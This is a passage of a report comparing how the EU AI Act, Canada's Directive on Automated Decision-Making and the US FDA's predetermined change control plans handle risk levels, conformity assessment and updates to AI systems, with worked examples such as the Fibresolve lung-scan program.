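In summer, the provider adds applications for warehouse jobs to the training data at a customer's request. The model now finds 90%, but the gap between men and women has grown to six points. This is a substantial modification because the plan didn't include warehouse jobs and the larger gap affects compliance with the requirements on risk and bias. Even though the overall score has improved, the provider has to reduce the gap and go through Annex VI again before release.

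Most real cases will be less clear. If the provider had added the warehouse jobs and the gap had stayed at two points, the change would be unplanned but might not affect compliance. It could still change the intended purpose, depending on how broadly the provider had originally described that purpose. Under Annex VI, the provider answers such questions itself. Under Annex VII, it must report any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a full assessment or to examine only the change and issue a supplement to the certificate.

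For a firm that retrains every week, this is far more practical than TÜV AUSTRIA's rule that every update needs a follow-up audit. But the Act doesn't fix how precise the plan has to be, and a plan that allowed retraining on "new data as required", with generous limits, would permit almost any change. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

The Act also has no rule for the false passes that build up over repeated tests, so a careful assessor would ask for the plan to include a correction, such as the fallback procedure.

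Schweighofer and colleagues left open who is responsible when a customer adapts a certified model. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the duty to have it assessed. The same applies to a customer that converts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then supply the documentation, explain known ways the system fails and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly that customers may not convert its system to a high-risk use, and many providers will presumably do so.

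### Dates, standards and notified bodies

Sources differ on when the EU adopted the amendment because the process had several steps. According to a footnote to the regulation in the EU's Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Parliament's vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

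| Systems | Original start of the high-risk rules | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The reasons for the delay were practical. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities.

The rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. If one unit is sold before that date, all later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A firm could launch its hiring software in November 2027 and go on selling it without any conformity assessment, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Like a ban on altering certified models, this exemption gives firms a reason not to improve their software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

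One harmonised standard had been published by October 2026. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A single standard is unlikely to cover every requirement, from training data to cybersecurity, so self-assessment for biometric systems will be of little use until more standards are published or the Commission issues common specifications.

Probably no notified bodies have been designated under the Act yet. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in 2026 that designation could begin only after further EU and national measures, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess all the medical devices that contain high-risk AI. Team-NB's members would have to go through designation, so they have an interest in making it simpler, but it is hard to dispute how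 little time would remain.

As a temporary solution, the European Union lets notified bodies that already assess regulated products also assess the AI in them, if an authority has checked their independence, expertise and staff under the product law. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's recitals, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the product rules start to apply. The article itself sets only the application deadline and doesn't specify what a body may do while its application is pending.

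This arrangement doesn't help with biometric systems, for which the rules start sooner. A new annex also divides designations by subject and technology. To assess the software in *RIOT*, a body would need one code for emotion recognition and presumably another for systems that process images. The division should keep bodies from assessing technology they don't understand, but it may also leave some systems without a qualified body even after the first designations.

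### Too heavy or too weak

When the Commission published its draft in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. Organisations using such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

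These figures are for a single assessment. If the hiring software needed a new one every quarter at the same price, verification alone would cost €12,000 to €30,000 a year. The provider's costs will depend heavily on whether its planned updates are exempt from reassessment. The estimates also predate the final Act. In 2026 the EU's legislators acknowledged that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, which they blamed on delays in producing standards and setting up authorities.

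Raposo argued in September 2026 that the duties on high-risk systems are excessive. The complaint is easiest to understand for products that must already pass a strict assessment under another law. *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that speakers at the society's Barcelona conference wanted simpler rules for AI in healthcare products.

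The amendment already partly meets this objection. Small firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps" will get a simplified form for the technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where providers can skip AI requirements because a product law offers equal or better protection. For other systems, the substance of Articles 9 to 15 is almost unchanged, and much of it is ordinary good practice. TÜV AUSTRIA expects representative data and a properly separated test set even from systems that can't hurt anyone. The cost of proving compliance in the prescribed form is harder to defend, especially for a small firm with one product.

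Jacobs and colleagues make the opposite objection, that self-assessment under Annex VI is too weak. No outsider takes part, and the provider checks its management system and monitoring plan only once. Written procedures show little until someone has seen whether staff follow them over time, which is why Annex VII includes later audits. An example of the danger is the second *RIOT* study, in which the assessors passed their own model on fairness despite its poor results for older people. Accreditation bodies gain work when the law requires outside assessors, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

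According to the Act's recitals, compulsory outside assessment should start with a narrow range of uses because certifiers know product safety well but have little experience with the other risks of AI. With no notified bodies yet in place, a wider duty would have kept many systems off the market or led to hurried audits. Outside audits can also fail badly, as they did when the French firm PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Authorities still supervise self-assessed systems and can demand the documents, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

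Those powers deter careless providers only if the authorities use them, and an authority may not examine a hiring program until someone complains. Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them low, or why. The case for outside assessment is therefore stronger for hiring programs than for toys, whose faults buyers can often see. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to the other seven areas without a new act of Parliament and Council. Once there are enough competent notified bodies, the main argument for letting providers assess their own employment and welfare systems will no longer hold.

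## Canada's four impact levels for government decisions

Under the EU AI Act, most providers of welfare and hiring software assess their own products. Canada's federal government has similarly assessed the software it uses since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, issued the directive, and its secretariat maintains it.

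The directive applies to simple statistical formulas as well as to AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also applies to software that only advises an officer, who then makes the decision. Systems still in testing are exempt. Before deploying any other covered system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score determines which of four impact levels applies to the system.

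### From effects on people to points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines four impact levels by a decision's likely effect on rights, health or well-being, economic interests and ecosystems.

| Level | Size of the effect | Duration and reversibility | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | 0–25% |
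| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% |

These definitions describe a scale of severity, but a system's level depends on its score in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions on risk and 41 on what the department has done to reduce that risk (mitigation).

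| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automation, groups served) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who built it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, security classification) | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
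| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77, gets a discount of 15% on its raw score:

current score = raw impact score, if the mitigation score is below 62

current score = 0.85 × raw impact score, if it is 62 or more

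A system's level depends on its current score as a percentage of the maximum, 169. Suppose a department builds software to recommend which disability claims to refuse, and the department's answers add up to 95 risk points. That is 56% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. If the department also earns at least 62 mitigation points, the current score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system moves down to Level II.

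The points don't follow the level definitions very closely. The 20 questions on impact account for less than a third of the maximum score, and the questions on data for slightly more. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other points would score 52 out of 169, or 31%. That would put it in Level II, which is meant for moderate and probably reversible effects. It would need another 76 of the remaining 117 points to reach Level IV. In practice, software that decides such serious matters will nearly always use personal data, which also adds points. Still, adding up points allows low scores in some areas to offset a grave harm in another. TÜV AUSTRIA's rule prevents this because the worst consequence sets the level.

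Under another instruction with a similar effect, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, not knowing therefore counts as low risk. A more cautious scheme would use the highest score until the department found the answer.

### An Employment Insurance tool at Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department that runs the country's unemployment benefits, has a machine-learning tool for claims that may need recalculating. The tool looks for claims that recalculation would not change, so that officers can spend their time on the others. When asked about the tool's capabilities, the department ticked the option for analysing large data sets to categorise, process and triage material.

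The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this tool show a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Mitigation did not reduce the impact score, so the current score is also 30, which places the tool at Level I. The department used an older questionnaire with fewer questions, so its 30 points can't be compared with today's maximum of 169.

At Level I, the department needs no peer review and doesn't have to tell claimants that software is involved. The low rating is easy to defend if the tool only postpones pointless work, but when the tool is wrong, someone may miss a correction to their benefit. One safeguard in the assessment is that officers do the recalculation if the claimant asks about the file. This would work better if claimants were notified, since those who don't know that software has set their file aside have less reason to ask.

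### How the duties rise

Departments have some duties at every level, including consulting lawyers, testing for bias before launch, monitoring the system, and telling people how they can challenge a decision. Other duties depend on the level, and the table shows the main ones in the directive's 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
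| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A person must make the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

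Explanations also become more specific to the person as the impact level rises. At Level I, a department may publish a general account of how the system reaches common results. At the highest levels, it must give anyone who is refused a benefit or service an explanation with the decision.

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The amendments kept the four levels. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, notes that older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

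The requirements in the table increase most between Level II and Level III. Software may refuse a disability claim with no person involved up to Level II, but from Level III a person must make the final decision and the department's top official must approve the system.

### Whether good safeguards should lower the level

The discount matters most at that step. A department that goes from 61 to 62 mitigation points can avoid the requirement for a human decision, even though a wrongly refused claimant loses the same income either way.

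The Secretariat's guidance says that carrying out the measures required at a given level doesn't change the level. Only a new assessment can do that. Departments have to complete the questionnaire twice, first when design begins and again before launch, so safeguards they adopt in between can count towards the 62 points the second time.

Assuming that the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage, the discount has this effect:

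| Raw impact score | Level without the discount | Level with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 44–50 | II | I |
| 86–100 | III | II |
| 128–150 | IV | III |

The discount can't lower a system by more than one level, but because it is a percentage, it takes the most points off the highest-risk systems. It moves 23 of the 42 possible whole-number scores at Level IV down to Level III.

The discount has some merit because safeguards can reduce both the likelihood and the duration of harm. Representative data make a wrong refusal less likely, and a quick appeal makes it easier to reverse. The discount may also persuade departments to adopt safeguards early. However, many of the points are for things that the directive or privacy law already requires, such as a way to challenge decisions. A department can also reach 62 points without consulting anyone, since the other mitigation questions are worth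 67.

The objection therefore holds, at least for the move from Level III to Level II, because a good appeals process is a poor reason to remove a human decision that might have prevented the appeal. The Secretariat could fix this by setting the level from the raw score and publishing the mitigation score beside it. It is unclear how often the discount has changed a level in practice, but it made no difference to the Employment Insurance tool.

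### Peer review, the nearest thing to an audit

Departments answer the questions about their own systems, so the assessment is first-party, and nobody issues a certificate. The Secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions. The peer review required from Level II upwards is the closest thing to an outside audit.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses the reviewers, who may be academics, officials from elsewhere in government, researchers from civil society or paid contractors. They should normally have at least five years of relevant experience. They first check the questionnaire answers against the evidence and confirm the system's impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has resolved them, because the impact level determines which other duties apply.

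The reviewers then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and the plans for running the system. They get access to the model where possible, but they don't have to reproduce its results. Their report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. A Level IV system needs at least two independent reports. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use.

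The review is a real check, especially because reviewers begin with the impact level. It is weaker than certification because the department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, and officials still decide whether to launch. The guide lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest and warns against departments reviewing each other's work, but it lets the department that wants the system decide whether a conflict is acceptable.

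An underestimate is most useful to a department when it moves a system down to Level I, where no reviewer sees the answers. A system that scores 44 needs a reviewer, who might notice that the score should be higher. If the department answers one question too favourably, the system could score 43 and need no review.

### When the assessment must be repeated

After launch, a department must review and update its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The department chooses the schedule, and there is no maximum interval between reviews. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, affect many people, or operate in quickly changing conditions.

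These rules leave open whether retraining counts as a change. Suppose the department retrains its disability model every month on recent claims. The model's function (recommending refusals) and scope (disability claims) stay the same, so the department could reasonably conclude that nothing has changed, even if the new model treats some applicants quite differently. Monitoring might reveal the difference, but the rule for updating the questionnaire would not clearly require a new assessment. The guide also sets no date for another peer review, since it ties the review to the launch.

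The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (March 2026), from a US think tank, is more specific. It is voluntary guidance for police forces, courts, prisons and community organisations, which classify their own systems as low or substantial risk. They answer eight questions, such as whether a system influences arrests or sentences, and a single "yes" will usually make the risk substantial, whatever the other answers. Substantial-risk systems need validation by experts independent of both vendor and agency, and written approval from the agency's head. The Council's *Appendix H* adds a re-assessment every year and an immediate one after any of five events: a change to the system's core functions, learning or decision logic; use for a new purpose or population; signs of errors or declining performance; evidence of bias or other rights problems; and a change in the law, policy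 or human rights environment. If the risk level rises, the agency should start meeting the stricter requirements at once, and if the use turns out to be prohibited, it should switch the system off. Under these rules, a retrained model that had begun to treat one group worse would be re-assessed, provided somebody was measuring how it treated different groups. Oddly, vendors are supposed to carry out the new assessment, although agencies are responsible for the first one.

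### The compliance record

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced the first federal AI register in November 2025 (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in it, from 42 organisations. Not all of these need an assessment. Only 39%, or about 160, were in production, and many are chatbots or drafting tools that make no decisions about people.

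86% of the systems are for internal use, and some of those probably fall under the directive. One highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Only officials use it, but it needs an assessment if it helps them decide. The register doesn't show which systems the directive covers, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa proposes that each entry link to the system's assessment, and notes that these assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "(and some are)".

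There is apparently no official breakdown of the published assessments by impact level. This is a serious gap, because the distribution would show whether departments' scores bunch just below the thresholds. It would also show whether hardly any systems have reached Level IV, which could mean that the government avoids such uses or that the questionnaire underrates them.

The immigration department, IRCC, gives the most favourable account. In *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to Parliament, it said that it had published more assessments than any other federal body and that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. It had also received a perfect compliance score in a government management report. None of this shows that its questionnaire answers were correct.

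Reviews of the directive have mostly led to more detailed rules. During the third review, in 2022, people inside and outside government asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for a public register, stronger oversight, and assessments that were better and easier to find. In its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Secretariat recommended that departments publish assessments and peer reviews before launch, and the 2023 text requires both. The questionnaire has also grown. An early version had about 60 questions, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The Secretariat's 2024 version had 85, and the current one, updated after the fourth review, has 106. The added questions may make the impact level more accurate, but departments still answer them for their own systems.

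Work on the second version of the register, due by the end of 2026, had not begun in December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The government then consulted the public from January to March 2026 on what the new version should contain.

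## Medical devices in the United States: approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs permission from a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before selling it, whereas a Canadian department arranges the review of its own software and decides whether to launch it. The FDA's permission is a licence, not a certificate. Since the end of 2022, it can also cover changes that the maker has planned but not yet made, which is useful for software that the maker intends to retrain.

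### Three classes of device

The class depends on how much control a device needs to be reasonably safe and effective.

| Class | Controls | Usual route to market | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | General controls, such as registration, labelling and manufacturing rules | Often none, since many devices are exempt from review | Elastic bandage |
| II | General controls plus special controls, which are requirements for one type of device | 510(k) notification, or a De Novo request for a new type; some devices are exempt | CT scanner |
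| III | General and special controls are not enough | Premarket approval (PMA) | Pacemaker |

In a PMA, the maker has to show directly that the device is reasonably safe and effective. In a 510(k), it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

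A new type of device has no predicate and would start in class III. In response to a De Novo request, the FDA can place it in class I or II instead (FDA, 2021). Later devices of the same type can then use it as their predicate.

The FDA (2021) puts a device in class II when general controls are not enough but it has enough information to write special controls that are. Unlike TÜV AUSTRIA's tiers, this class depends on whether the FDA knows how to control the danger, so a device can be in class II even if the worst outcome is death.

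### The international grid for software

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, proposed a grid for software that is a medical device in its own right. The grid assigns a category based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output, with category IV the highest.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
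|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, and informs it if the output only adds to what the doctor knows. A program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans is in category IV, but one that only moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list is in category III.

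Neither axis depends on the maker's estimate of how often its software fails, but the maker does write the statement of what the software is for, and has an incentive to say that it only "informs" clinical decisions. A tired doctor may still treat that information as a diagnosis.

The grid's categories differ from the FDA's classes. The agency drew on the forum's principles in a 2019 discussion paper, which also introduced the idea of approving changes in advance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a paper about devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), that paper's risk scheme also has two axes: how independently the device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

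### When a software change needs a new submission

The ordinary rule for changing a device depends on its route to market. After a 510(k), the maker needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use or for any change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. After a PMA, the threshold is lower, and any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the approval, with some exceptions. The maker records other changes in its own files and, after a PMA, also reports them to the FDA periodically.

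The maker first judges which kind of change it has. Even an improvement can require a new submission, since a large gain affects effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) includes an invented example in which a company retrains software for ultrasound images of the shoulder. The company wants the label to mention better results in some of the children for whom the device is already authorised. It had not planned this change in advance, so it needs a new submission.

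A firm that retrains its model every month could need a dozen submissions a year. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after sale, makers generally lock their models after authorisation instead.

### The predetermined change control plan

Congress created an alternative in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its device. If the FDA authorises both, changes consistent with the plan need no new submission. The EU's exception for planned changes is similar, but providers that assess themselves also judge their own plans.

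The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts and applies to the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes. It also has a flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance isn't binding, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The details below follow the 2024 edition.

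**Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It also states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that helps primary-care providers assess photographs of skin lesions. The maker tested it with one camera and plans to extend it to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification.

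The **modification protocol** covers the data, retraining, performance tests and release of the update, with pass marks set in advance. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. For the skin program, the protocol would specify the minimum performance on a new phone and how to measure it.

The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the version just before it. If each update may be up to two percentage points worse than the previous version, the device could be ten points worse after five updates, even though each update looked acceptable compared with the one before. Comparing it with the original would reveal the decline.

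If an update fails its test, the maker must record the failure and may not implement the update. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, so it can't keep retesting until the model passes.

In the **impact assessment**, the maker compares the device with and without each change, describes the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol deals with the risks. The maker must also consider the changes together. For example, the skin program might work on a new phone or after retraining, but do badly when the retrained model runs on the new phone.

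### What a plan may not cover

By law, every change described in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. A device cleared through a 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA generally wants the indications for use, meaning the patients and conditions the device is for, to stay the same, but it makes an exception for some changes, such as use with an additional piece of equipment.

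The FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for these updates. But a plan "is not blanket permission for autonomous learning" or for replacing the model without restriction, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

In the skin example, the maker may add two phones that pass the planned tests. But it needs a new submission to use a thermal camera, which the plan didn't mention. It also needs one for a version that patients use themselves, because a worried patient may misread a result that a clinician would question.

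A change can also be in the plan and still need a new submission. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA requires a new submission because the maker didn't carry out the test it had promised.

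The ordinary rule applies to any change that the plan doesn't list. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission. If a maker departs from its plan and sells the device, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop the sales.

Under a plan, the FDA reviews the tests before anyone has run them. The maker then runs them, judges the results and keeps the records under its quality management system, so the arrangement's reliability depends a good deal on that system. The FDA must refuse a PMA, including its plan, if the maker's manufacturing methods and controls break the quality rules, but it may withhold 510(k) clearance on these grounds only if the failure is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. Most AI devices go through 510(k), so the FDA often relies on a quality system that it did not have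 to approve first.

### Fibresolve, a lung-scan program with a plan

Fibresolve, from the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans of people who may have interstitial lung disease, a group of more than 200 disorders. It reports each result as either "suggestive" of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a serious form of lung scarring, or inconclusive.

A false alarm from Fibresolve could lead doctors to withhold a cure for the disease the patient actually has, and the patient could die. On TÜV AUSTRIA's 2021 scale, that would mean CL 3. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency put the program in class II because special controls could reduce the risk. These controls include clinical testing against a suitable comparison, such as doctors doing the same task, and a warning to use the result only alongside other findings. Under its label, the program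 is also to be used as part of a discussion among specialists.

The most relevant test included 137 patients whose scans met the required quality. A panel of five experts judged the same cases without seeing biopsy results. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Fibresolve | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients found, of 40 | 22 (55%) | 8 (20%) |
| Other patients wrongly flagged, of 97 | 17 (18%) | 5 (5%) |

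The program found more of the sick patients than the panel did but raised more false alarms. Imvaria's targets were to find at least about as many IPF patients as the panel and to clear more than 80% of patients without IPF. The FDA objected to this combination because both targets favoured the program. The panel was cautious about diagnosing IPF, so its detection rate was easy to match, and the 80% target was well below the rate at which the panel cleared patients without IPF.

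The targets were so weak that random guessing could meet them. In the full set of 300 patients, the panel found 13% of those with IPF. A program that flagged 15% of all patients at random would, on average, find 15% of the IPF patients and clear 85% of the others, which is better than both targets. Fibresolve did far better than chance, finding 41% of the IPF patients and clearing 87% of the others. The maker had chosen the targets, and a sceptical reviewer objected to them.

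The FDA still granted the request, citing a "small probable benefit" and the difficulty of diagnosing IPF. It considered the benefit highly uncertain, partly because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018, and required that a further study with modern scans be done after the product went on sale.

Imvaria later applied to add a plan, using its own original device as the predicate. The FDA received the application on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November. The public summary from the FDA (2025) lists three permitted changes: a different model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs such as age, sex and lung-function tests. For each change, Imvaria must show that the new version is equivalent to the previous one by the statistical standards of the original review.

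The impact assessment in the summary has little detail. For all three changes, the main risk listed is that performance gets worse, and the remedy is to measure it on the test set, but the summary gives no pass marks. The FDA lets makers keep trade secrets out of public summaries, so the full plan may be more exact, but a doctor who reads the summary can't tell how much an update is allowed to worsen performance.

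In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), who include Imvaria's chief executive, compared the first update, version 2, with version 1 on the same 300 patients. Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The protocol allowed version 2 to score up to ten percentage points lower on either measure. The paper dates the plan to the original De Novo authorisation, but the FDA's summary of that decision doesn't mention a plan.

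| Measure, 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPF patients found | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals stay well above −10, so version 2 passed. It found three more IPF patients and raised three fewer false alarms, a difference that could easily be chance. The permitted loss was large for a program that found only 41% of IPF patients before the update. A drop of ten percentage points would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients it used to find, although the update also had to meet the original targets.

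When both versions are tested on the same patients, a difference between them can't come from one having had easier cases. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also point out that this is far quicker than a new clinical study for each revision. But these are the old scans that worried the FDA, so the result is weak evidence of performance on modern ones. Reusing the 300 patients for every version also carries the risk that led Nessler and colleagues to reject fixed test sets.

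Version 2 also combines two of the permitted changes, a new architecture and new inputs. The company's researchers call it a single modification and credit the new inputs with the improvement. Their comparison can't show that the inputs caused it, since the architecture changed at the same time.

### How many devices have a plan

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues note in the recall study described below.

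*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices they found (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). They also looked for four elements in each plan: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found all four reported for only 72% of the devices with plans, so at least one was missing for about a dozen.

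Dabek and colleagues call the low number a missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on an EU proposal to introduce such plans, notes that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. A plan may also save little time. Fibresolve's 510(k) took just over four months, and a firm that updates its model once every two years might tolerate that wait. The final guidance also came late in the period studied, so the share may rise.

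Regulators are extending the use of predetermined change control plans. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on these plans for medical devices in general, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published its own guidance for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

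The best-known evidence on how authorised AI devices perform is a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched all 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list to its recall database. They also sorted the devices by the clinical validation reported in FDA summaries: none, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial, which follows new patients.

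Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of those recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 for delayed or lost functions. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

After adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, that would mean a recall rate of about 8% for those without it. According to MedTech Dive, Tinglong Dai, who led the study, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

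It is plausible that missing clinical tests led to recalls, because a clinical test can reveal errors before they affect patients, but the study can't show that they did. Some AI devices are large machines with a learned component, and 27 of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with the model. Makers of such machines may also be less likely to report clinical tests. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors press these companies to launch quickly. The companies may also sell more units, so somebody is more likely to notice a fault.

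Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study relied on public reports of validation, left out software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. *AEGIS* also points out that a model that slowly gets worse as patients or scanners change may never cause a reportable event, so the absence of recalls doesn't necessarily mean that a device is good.

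### Does similarity weaken the requirements?

Lee and colleagues think the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI, because a maker can get clearance without any prospective test on people. The predicate, the existing device to which a new one is compared, may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device, and the FDA's standard clearance letter still refers to products sold before 28 May 1976. Small differences can add up, so the last device in a chain of comparisons may differ greatly from the first. If there was little evidence for the first device, there may be little for the later ones too.

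Machine learning makes it harder to compare a device with its predicate. Two programs can have the same purpose, read the same scans and use what Fibresolve's summary calls "machine learning pattern recognition", yet fail on different patients, which a table of shared features won't show. Class II is supposed to have stricter requirements than class I, but a maker can meet them without good evidence if it only has to match a weak predicate.

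The government's public reply to the study didn't address this argument. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers and remained committed to safe and effective devices.

A class II device cleared for its similarity to a predicate must also meet the special controls that apply to every device of its type. A competitor that uses Fibresolve as its predicate must therefore supply clinical performance data, compare its program with a suitable clinical control and include enough cases from important groups of patients. Section 515C adds a safeguard against long chains of small changes. If a predicate has changed under a plan, a competitor must compare its device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version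 in a new submission.

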